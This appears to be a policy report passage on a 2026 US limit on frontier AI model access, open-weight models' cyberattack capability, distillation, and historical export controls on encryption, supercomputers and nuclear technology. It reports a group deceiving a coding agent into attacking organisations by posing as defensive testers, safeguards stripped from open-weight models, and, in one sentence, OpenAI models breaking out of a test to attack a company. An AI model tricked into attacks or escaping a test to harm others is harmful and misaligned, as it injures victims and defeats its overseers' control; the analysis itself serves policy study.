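*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey study of the episode, reports that companies that had built the models into their operations had to stop mid-task. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. Most customers probably switched to another model. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still available, so an excluded company could continue with a slightly older model without turning to a Chinese supplier or waiting for its government to build one.

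Governments reacted with warnings and plans. The French president said Europeans could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a scramble for alternative suppliers, but the order's effect is hard to find in usage figures. Use of Chinese open-weight models on the routing service OpenRouter began rising in late 2024, so the order cannot have started the rise. The trend is also so steep that the effect of a suspension of under three weeks would be hard to see.

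The large national AI programmes also predate the order. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since the beginning of 2024. The European Union wants to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. The order may help such programmes win money, but most would not protect a country from another order. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 index in which about 70 per cent of national projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The European sites will also need imported chips.

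Few countries can afford full independence. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of the final training run for a leading model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. Running an open-weight model on a country's own machines is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical services. A determined state can also build a model as capable as last year's, because better methods alone halve the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

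Some governments negotiate instead. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. This secures access to better technology, but Washington can still withdraw it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. If the comparison holds, the order's main effect on allies will take years to appear, and a short interruption could lead them to switch to alternatives on a large scale because it showed that access can be interrupted.

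### What an excluded user could still get

The relevant measure for a limit aimed at cyberattacks is how well the best unrestricted model can attack computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. It estimates that the open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

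AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, that range from novice to expert level. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into step by step. The main range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Open-weight model and test | Closed model for comparison | Lag | Cost, open against closed |
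|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, separate tasks | About equal to Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 against $15.17 a task |
| GLM-5.2, The Last Ones | About equal to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 against $85 a run |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, separate tasks | About equal to Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 against $12.50 a task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | $1.19 against $85 a run (the price for Opus 4.5) |

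The costs use advertised prices, and the per-task costs cover only tasks that both models solved every time. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a later model, GLM-5.3, at the longer end of AISI's lag estimates.

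AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The first good evidence on this came from Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was more capable at cyberattacks than any other open-weight model the two bodies had tested, but well behind the leading American models.

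ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards exploiting each. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading US models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

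On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, a standard statistical calculation shows that Kimi K3's true success rate could be anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Still, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

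The range is easier to attack than a real network because it has a path deliberately built in for the attacker, no active defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker who fails nine times against a real company may not get a tenth attempt. The overall comparison of cyber skills uses only ExploitBench for Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's margin of error is wider than the other models'.

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer can't do that, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Suppose the best US model would complete the range in 70 per cent of attempts without safeguards, and its safeguards stop a share s of harmful attempts. Its success rate for an attacker is then

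0.7 × (1 − s)

This falls below Kimi K3's 10 per cent when s is more than about 86 per cent. Anthropic claims that s is more than 99 per cent for one known technique, but nobody knows what it is for a determined attacker who tries many techniques. If it is close to that, an attacker may already do better with the weaker model, because it doesn't refuse.

### Distillation

Through distillation, a developer without access to a restricted model's parameters can still learn from its answers. The developer puts a large number of questions to the restricted model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the replies. When the teacher returns only text, the student's training minimises

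loss = −Σ log p(y | x)

where x is a question, y is the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student would give that answer. The sum runs over all the collected pairs. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. This takes much less computation than discovering good answers by trial and error, which is why it attracts developers with few chips.

In distillation, the student model learns only from the teacher's outputs, so if the teacher refuses to write exploits, those outputs contain none to learn from. Distillation works well for ways of reasoning, writing style and common tasks, because a few examples can illustrate them. It is less suited to broad knowledge, which would take an enormous number of questions to draw out, or to skills that depend on recovering from mistakes over a long task. It also doesn't give the student's developer any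 more chips for serving users.

This last limit may help explain Kimi K3's uneven results. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation could explain why the model is so far behind on exploits. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi judges the model "somewhat distilled" and thinks it is about six months behind overall. He thinks the gap is smaller in the later stages of training, when a developer would use a teacher model's answers, than in the initial training on large amounts of text. Both are outside judgements based on the model's performance, and there are other explanations. Moonshot may have lacked the computing power to train its model on long attacks, or may not have tried to teach it to write exploits.

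If safeguards do keep dangerous skills out of a model's answers, they protect against distillation as well as direct misuse. Restricting access by nationality protects less because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, such restrictions are hard to enforce on individual accounts. A distiller also needs an account only long enough to collect the answers, and losing access afterwards doesn't remove what the student model has learned from them.

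### Demand for models without safeguards

People who want help with an attack can try to deceive a closed model or use an open one. The best-documented case of deception is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent through commercial accounts and persuaded the agent that it was doing defensive testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The group evaded Anthropic's rules, but no law at the time barred it from using the model.

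The closed model had two disadvantages for the group. It invented some of its results, so people had to check them, and it ran where Anthropic could watch it. Anthropic now keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate this kind of misuse. When an open-weight model runs on a private machine, nobody can monitor it or ban its users.

AISI says that anyone with a model's parameters can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. This was hardly necessary in AISI's own tests, where DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but never enough to impede the work. Someone who wants a model without safeguards therefore needs a black market much less than someone who wants a restricted chip. A smuggler has to obtain each chip before selling it, while a model can be copied any number of times at almost no cost. The price of using a model is mostly the price of the computing,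 which is not always low. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models, found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on its general index, nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04.

Part of the demand is legitimate. Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests to be more certain of catching harmful ones, and many users have complained. A security engineer whose work keeps triggering the classifier has a good reason to use an open model. According to The Decoder, the AI company Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the company. Tighter safeguards can therefore lead both defenders and attackers to use models that nobody monitors.

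### Whether the United States could close the open-weight route

In July 2026, reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models divided the American AI industry. On 22 July, the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked the government to regulate dangerous capabilities and uses instead of publication. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week. Companies on both sides had money at stake, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

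Moonshot later released Kimi K3's parameters under a custom licence, TechInformed reports. A US rule could still considerably reduce legal use of the model by stopping American cloud companies from hosting it and American firms from using it. The rule could not retrieve copies already downloaded, and criminals and foreign intelligence services would have little reason to obey it. Probably few ordinary businesses would evade the rule, since they can buy American models instead, but nearly all attackers would.

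The Little Tech Association would allow stricter rules for government and critical infrastructure when a foreign adversary operates the model remotely, but not when an American company runs a downloaded copy itself. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the same distinction, and advise governments to keep lawful copies of the models they depend on, along with the machines to run them. China could also end the supply of new models by forbidding its companies to publish them. This would slow the spread of later models more than an American ban would, but it would not affect models already released.

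### How long a limit on access lasts

Restricting access to a model can keep its capabilities from a determined user only until an unrestricted model matches them. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. If Commerce had never lifted its order and open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind, one would have matched Fable 5's cyber skills between October 2026 and January 2027. The order lasted 18 days, which is 8 to 15 per cent of that lag.

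The lag could be longer for the most dangerous skills. Three months after the April jump, Kimi K3 could not complete any full exploits on a benchmark where the leading US models did so about half the time. An average across many tasks can hide this gap because models gain the easier skills first. A longer lag in dangerous skills would be a good reason to restrict a few abilities, as Fable 5's classifiers do, and leave the rest of the model available.

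Frontier models also keep improving during the delay. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range with no planted attack route and much stronger defences than The Last Ones. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively. The test was easier than attacking a well-run company's network because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation that OpenAI had limited to approved partners in June, failed every time.

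A government that wants to keep attackers several months behind therefore has to restrict each new generation as it appears. Each restriction creates a separate delay, which is useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems. But the June order ended well before an open model could have caught up with Fable 5. From the first evening, it had cut off American companies, allied governments and Anthropic's own staff for a disputed security benefit. OpenAI also planned to keep its restriction for only weeks. Both limits were due to be lifted by choice, months before substitute models would have made them useless.

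## US export limits on encryption and computers in the 1990s

US limits on AI chips and models are still changing, so how they will end is not yet known. In the 1990s the United States also limited exports of encryption software and fast computers. It dropped most of the encryption limits in 2000, and it kept raising the limit on computer speed until ordinary machines were many times faster than the original limit.

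### Keys short enough to break

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit (binary digit) of key length doubles the number of possibilities. For much of the 1990s, the strongest encryption that American companies could easily export in ordinary software had a 40-bit key. At home they could sell any strength, and web browsers for the American market offered 128 bits. The capability gap was therefore

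2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶

The US government wanted encryption keys used abroad to be short enough for its intelligence agencies to break, but by the mid-1990s other people could break them too. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the 40-bit key to an encrypted Netscape browser session. His announcement, *SSL challenge -- broken*, reports that about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers searched a little over half of the possible keys in eight days. A student then showed that he could break a session with $584 of computing, although Netscape had estimated the cost at $10,000 or more.

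In January 1997 Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (1997) that he had broken a 40-bit challenge cipher in just under three and a half hours. The decrypted message read, "This is why you should use a longer key". According to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*, he linked 250 idle workstations and tested 100 billion keys an hour.

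| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at Goldberg's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 11 hours |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 117 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 82 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.9 × 10²³ years |

On average, the right key is found halfway through the search. Even the longer search times were falling fast. Richard Clayton of Cambridge University says that a group organised from Zurich solved the same 40-bit challenge only minutes after Goldberg. Two weeks later the group had found a 48-bit key, using 3,500 computers that reached 1.5 trillion keys an hour, according to a press release forwarded by Farber (1997) in *Swiss-based Ph.D. Student Solves 48-bit Key*. At that speed, searching all 56-bit keys would take five and a half years instead of 82.

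By then, 56 bits was the new limit for many exports. Rules issued in 1996 let companies export encryption of any strength if it had key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the key. To encourage companies to develop such products, the rules also let them export 56-bit encryption without key recovery until January 1999. On 14 January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, relaxed the rules for strong encryption too. Its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the remaining controls: a review of each product before sale, reports after export, and a licence process for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and nations of concern.

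### Where foreign customers found strong encryption

People outside the United States could get strong encryption before 2000. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, recalls in *Attack of the week* (2015) that they could evade the export limits with almost no effort by getting past the checks on their location and downloading the strong version of Netscape. American firms avoided the limits instead. RSA Security, for example, hired foreign developers to write its encryption libraries because it was easier to import strong encryption than to export it.

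Substitution by foreign products is better documented. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms, which allow keys longer than 56 bits. The team presented its findings to Congress in June 1999, three months before the government announced that it would relax the export rules. The university's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the project as "arguably leading to changes" in those rules.

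A count like this is a poor measure of use, because a free program with a dozen users counts as much as a product used by a hundred banks. Some of the growth may also have come from a more thorough search. Mexico's total rose from one product to six because the team found five from a single company, which had existed since 1996. American companies still made more products than the rest of the world combined at the end of 1997, 963 against 656.

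The count also does not measure quality. Hoffman and colleagues thought foreign products were about as good as American ones on average, judging from those that one of the team's laboratories had bought or downloaded over the years. But they quote a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The study found that customers could not tell how strong a product was, so a foreign one with an impressive label could win sales even if it was less secure than advertised. The survey's sponsors also had a stake in the result. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser rules, paid part of the cost, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, an American security software company.

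Sales are more persuasive evidence, and the best example is Brokat, a German company that sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's export browsers. A US government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software, four years after its founding. Encryption brought in a tenth of its revenue or less, so American firms had also lost sales of other software because of the limit. The limit does not explain every foreign success. Check Point, an Israeli company that led the world market for firewalls, earned 45 per cent of its revenue in the United States, where customers could buy strong American encryption.

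The United States had also restricted its own companies more tightly than its allies restricted theirs. Koops (2005), in *Crypto Law Survey*, notes that COCOM, the group through which Western countries coordinated export controls, lifted its controls on mass-market encryption software in 1991. Most members followed the decision, but the United States kept separate rules. The Commerce and NSA study found, however, that every major producing country controlled encryption exports to some extent.

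### Whether weak defaults bought time

The case for the limit held even if some people could still get strong encryption, because most people use whatever security comes with their software. A weak default therefore leaves most traffic readable even when a stronger product is on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* says that the government hoped to influence the American market in the same way. It could not limit encryption at home, but it expected companies to avoid the cost of making one version for Americans and another for export.

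Netscape and Microsoft made two versions of their web browsers, so in this market the limit did not weaken the American version. That version shows roughly what foreigners would have had without the limit. From Netscape's first secure browsers in the mid-1990s until about 2000, foreigners got 40-bit encryption while Americans got 128-bit. The Commerce and NSA study found that American software still dominated world markets, and that the controls may have discouraged producers from improving the security of general-purpose programs. Commerce and the NSA were defending their own policy, but the finding fits what happened with browsers.

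The limit therefore probably delayed strong encryption by about five years for foreigners who relied on their browser's built-in encryption. The delay was short or non-existent for anyone who looked for something better. Banks bought stronger encryption from Brokat. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that sent a weak browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption. A foreign intelligence service or a careful criminal could also get such products. How much the NSA learned from everyone else remains secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much the limit benefited the US.

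The export limits exposed the customers who obeyed them. Once a student could break a 40-bit key in an afternoon, criminals could too. A calculation based only on the displaced share would miss this harm, because these customers had displaced nothing. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that widespread encryption was inevitable and on balance beneficial, and that the United States should gradually relax its controls but not abolish them.

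### The weak modes that outlived the rule

SSL, the protocol Netscape developed to secure web connections, had to work with both American and export browsers. Its designers therefore had each browser and server negotiate the strongest encryption they both supported. The options included deliberately weak "export" modes. When the export rules changed, engineers left these modes in SSL's successor, TLS, and in much server software, mainly so that old programs could still connect.

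In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. It relied on export-grade RSA, a method in which the server sends the browser a public key of at most 512 bits. RSA keys are longer than the keys discussed above because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number, which takes far less work than trying every value. An attacker between the browser and the server could alter the browser's request so that the server offered a weak key. Some browsers, including Apple's Safari, had a bug that made them accept a weak key they had not requested. Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer, factored such keys on rented computers in about seven and a half hours for $104 each. Many servers used the same weak key until somebody restarted them, so factoring one key could expose many connections.

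*Attack of the week* reports scans in which 36.7 per cent of 14 million sites with trusted certificates still supported the weak mode, including those of the White House and the NSA. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) also reports more than a third. Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, give a share of about 10 per cent among popular sites.

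Logjam followed two months later. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe how it attacked Diffie-Hellman, a way for two computers to agree on a shared secret using a large prime number. The export version used 512-bit primes, and more than 92 per cent of the vulnerable sites used one of the same two primes. After a week of computation on each prime, the team could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. The attack worked against 8.4 per cent of the million most popular sites that used encryption. It exploited a flaw in the TLS protocol, so unlike FREAK it did not need a bug in the browser.

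FREAK relied on an obsolete option that would probably not have existed without the export rule, but it also needed a programming mistake and fifteen years in which nobody removed the option. Green's account, which blames the policy and concludes that weakened encryption always ends up harming its makers, is therefore a little too simple. Researchers carried out both attacks as demonstrations and warned software companies so that they could fix the problem. It is unknown how often anyone secretly used the weak modes before then.

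### Supercomputers and the mass market

To control computer exports, officials rated each machine by its "composite theoretical performance", an estimate of how many operations it could perform in a second, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A computer above the threshold needed an export licence. TPP, the present measure for AI chips, is a later rating of the same kind. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers, with Western Europe and Japan in the first and Iran, Iraq and Libya in the last. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel.

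| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 2,000, up from 195 | Official definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| By the end of 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

The threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, as officials tried to keep up with the mass market. By August 2000 a single ordinary processor reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, well above the 1993 definition of a supercomputer. Manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS early in 2001, so the government set the limit at 28,000. When it raised the limit again in 2002, it argued that other countries would supply such computers if the United States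 did not, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*.

Two Stanford studies supplied the reasoning for these changes. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) concluded that nobody could effectively control the export of certain computers and tried to establish where control was still possible. The relaxation of the rules that President Clinton announced that October drew heavily on it. Its sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), examined whether the premises behind the limit still held: that important military uses needed fast computers, that hostile countries were able to pursue those uses, and that features of the computers made control possible. A sensible threshold therefore has to be above the performance of machines that anyone can buy but below what the dangerous uses require.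 As ordinary machines improve, that range narrows and may vanish.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, thought the administration had loosened the limit too early in 1996. In its 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, GAO reported that tier 3 countries could not freely get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. Russia, China and India had built their own, but these seemed to have limited capability. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in those countries. For large single machines, then, a limit of 2,000 MTOPS still had some effect, although officials had already abandoned that level for civilian buyers.

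### Networks of permitted machines

Two years later GAO judged the whole system ineffective because buyers could link permitted computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) cites clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. If performance simply added up, about twenty of the fastest mass-market processors would have been enough. This was avoidance, since every part was legal to export. One Indian centre advertised its own cluster design despite being on the Entity List.

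Clusters were imperfect substitutes for the restricted computers. Officials at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data around by hand. The limit may therefore still have slowed a weapons programme and taken up skilled workers' time after it no longer kept the programme from getting raw speed.

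The government's measure of computer performance, MTOPS, depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine fetched data from memory or passed it between processors. Government, industry and academic experts found at a 1997 meeting that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. GAO recommended a panel to study the whole system of controls, and the Commerce Department's advisers then convened a panel to develop a new measure. By 2006 the government was using "weighted teraflops" instead of MTOPS, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

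A better measure would not have shown whether the limit reduced risk. The 1998 Stanford study listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 between the old limit of 20,000 and the new one. The president's report to Congress in August 2000 discussed only 22. It argued that most countries in the middle tiers lacked the experience to use these computers for military work, but acknowledged that Russia and China had it. The Stanford researchers had asked the US national security agencies which countries could use which applications, and received few answers. So the government raised the limit without knowing what its rivals would do with the extra speed.

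### Text and machines

Encryption was hard to restrict because it could be shared as text. A programmer in any country who understood a published method could write the software, and users could then copy it for free, as they now copy the parameters of open-weight models. The government could make strong encryption less convenient but not scarce. Large computers were easier to control because few factories made the fastest ones and each machine had to be shipped across a border. Officials therefore had effective control over them for several years, until ordinary processors that anyone could buy became fast enough to replace them.

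Copying also affected what happened after each limit was relaxed. A computer built to stay under the 1996 threshold was soon obsolete, and its owner threw it away, but the export modes of SSL were copied from one version of the software to the next. OpenSSL was one of the libraries with the FREAK bug. A reader of *Attack of the week* points out that Eric Young and others wrote its ancestor in Australia, where the American rule did not apply.

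## Controls on nuclear technology

A nuclear weapon requires knowledge, which can spread as easily as an encryption method, but it also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which take industrial plants to produce. Since the 1970s, governments have tried to stop those plants from spreading. Some of the technology leaked anyway, most famously through the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, yet only three of the countries that began a serious weapons project after 1970 are known to have acquired a bomb. This makes nuclear technology the strongest historical case that a leaky limit can still restrain proliferation, though researchers disagree about how much of the restraint came from the limit.

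### The treaty and the suppliers' rules

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the advanced nuclear countries promise to share the benefits of civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects members' sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. India, which had not signed, tested a nuclear device in 1974. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree to restrict sales of sensitive nuclear goods.

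By 2014 the only countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty were India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and newly independent South Sudan. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work, and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. His count seems to leave out North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

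The forbidden technology has barely changed, while the countries subject to the limit have become better at engineering. The basic gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate out the isotope a bomb needs, dates from the 1960s. In Becker's terms, the value of a bomb has stayed roughly the same while the cost of making one in secret has fallen.

### The Khan network

In 1972 Khan took a job with a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European group that enriches uranium. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, reports that Dutch intelligence soon began to watch him, and that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that the monitoring could continue. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied centrifuge designs and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978 and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s.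 The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of the enrichment plant, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help and imposed no meaningful sanctions.

Khan had built a network to import parts for Pakistan. In the mid-1980s he reportedly began ordering twice as many as Pakistan needed and selling the surplus. Western intelligence services apparently missed the change because they thought he was working only for his own government.

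| Customer | Period | What Khan's network supplied | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | From about 1987 | Designs and, reportedly, more than 2,000 centrifuge parts | At least ten centrifuge models of its own by 2023 |
| North Korea | About 1997 to 2003; dates uncertain | About two dozen centrifuges and measuring equipment | Apparently about 2,000 machines at one site in 2010 |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 complete centrifuges, parts for 200 more, some of an order for 10,000, and a weapon design | Gave up its programme in December 2003 |

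Libya's order was by far the largest. A plant with 10,000 centrifuges needed about a million parts, many of them from a factory in Malaysia. The CIA believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), citing the memoirs of former CIA director George Tenet, reports that the Libyans replied that they thought the price was $200 million. Other countries were more cautious. In 1990 an intermediary offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap.

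By 2003 Western intelligence had informers inside the network. According to openDemocracy, British and American officials had argued about when to act, because some wanted to keep watching to learn who Khan's customers were. That October the authorities diverted the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship, to an Italian port and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him. Another container of parts, which had stayed on the ship, reached Libya in March.

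### What the controls did to Khan's customers

Supplier controls created Khan's market, because nobody would pay a smuggler $100 million for equipment they could buy legally. The controls also influenced where he did business. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* describes how his network evaded the NSG's rules by working through places with weak export laws, such as Malaysia, South Africa and Dubai. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have export controls, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Coping with the Nuclear Genie* notes.

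Without controls, however, Libya might have bought a complete plant, including installation, from an experienced company. Khan was a poor substitute. Apart from the Malaysian parts, much of the equipment he supplied came second-hand from Pakistan, and some was so bad that he had to replace it.

Experts disagree about whether Libya could have made the equipment work. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, think it could have been producing significant amounts of bomb material by the end of the decade if nobody had exposed the network. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because parts for the main order had been arriving for only a year and some essential ones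 never came. But Libya had bought its first centrifuges in 1997 and had made little progress with them six years later.

Iran made better use of what it bought. Albright and Hinderstein say that Khan's designs let it skip many difficult research steps, so the black market shortened the delay that the controls had caused in Iran.

Nuclear weapons projects in general have slowed down. According to Hymans, countries began seven dedicated projects before 1970, and all seven produced a bomb, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten begun since then, three had succeeded by 2013, taking about seventeen years on average. Hymans attributes little of the slowdown to controls, because it had begun by the 1980s, when inspections and export bans were still weak. The IAEA and Western intelligence missed Iraq's huge weapons project until the 1991 Gulf War. He blames leaders who interfered with their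 scientists, which was more common in countries that started later.

Lack of money does not explain the failures. Iraq spent about $1 billion, and the countries that failed were richer on average when they started than those that succeeded. But the effects of mismanagement and export controls are hard to separate, because a country that can't buy a working plant has to solve more problems itself, which is when bad management does the most damage.

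### Kemp's case against supply controls

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, doubts that most countries need a supplier like Khan. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods. He also thinks a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect.

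Kemp's main evidence is the history of about twenty centrifuge programmes. His team interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and he drew on formerly secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins gives a slightly different count, saying 13 out of 20 had no outside help. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared gradually in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, the suppliers organised their controls just as those controls were losing their effect on the spread of basic centrifuges.

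Some of the countries that worked alone, such as Italy and Sweden, were already industrialised, so their success is weak evidence of what a poorer country could do. Albright and Hinderstein maintain that Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), introducing a discussion with Albright and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, says that countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely build their programmes alone. This doesn't directly contradict Kemp, because a country may save several years by buying something it could eventually make itself.

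Kemp argues that the controls can't stop a competent government determined to enrich uranium, but he doesn't want to abolish them. He thinks they make centrifuges more laborious to build, restrict the spread of high-performance models, and help block routes to a bomb that don't use centrifuges. They may also add to the problems of a badly run programme, such as Libya's.

Albright and Hinderstein say that making the nuclear material is the hardest step in building a bomb. If Kemp is right that most countries could take this step, supply controls can't explain why so few have bombs. Most of the countries that mastered centrifuges never built a weapon, so they must have had other reasons to stop.

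### The countries that never started

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, thinks one reason was fear of American sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting one. A government that depends on the United States for trade or protection has a lot to lose, so it gives up the idea early. The governments that go ahead are mostly isolated ones with little to lose, and sanctions on them usually fail. This is a selection effect, because sanctions are imposed where the threat of them has already failed.

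Suppose that 20 countries want a bomb, of which 16 depend on the United States.

| Invented case | Dependent countries | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want a bomb | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Start a programme despite the threat | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Stop after sanctions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Continue | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The number of programmes has fallen from a potential 20 to five, a reduction of 75 per cent. Fourteen of the fifteen successes produced no sanctions case, so a study of sanctions alone would include only six cases and one success, a rate of 17 per cent.

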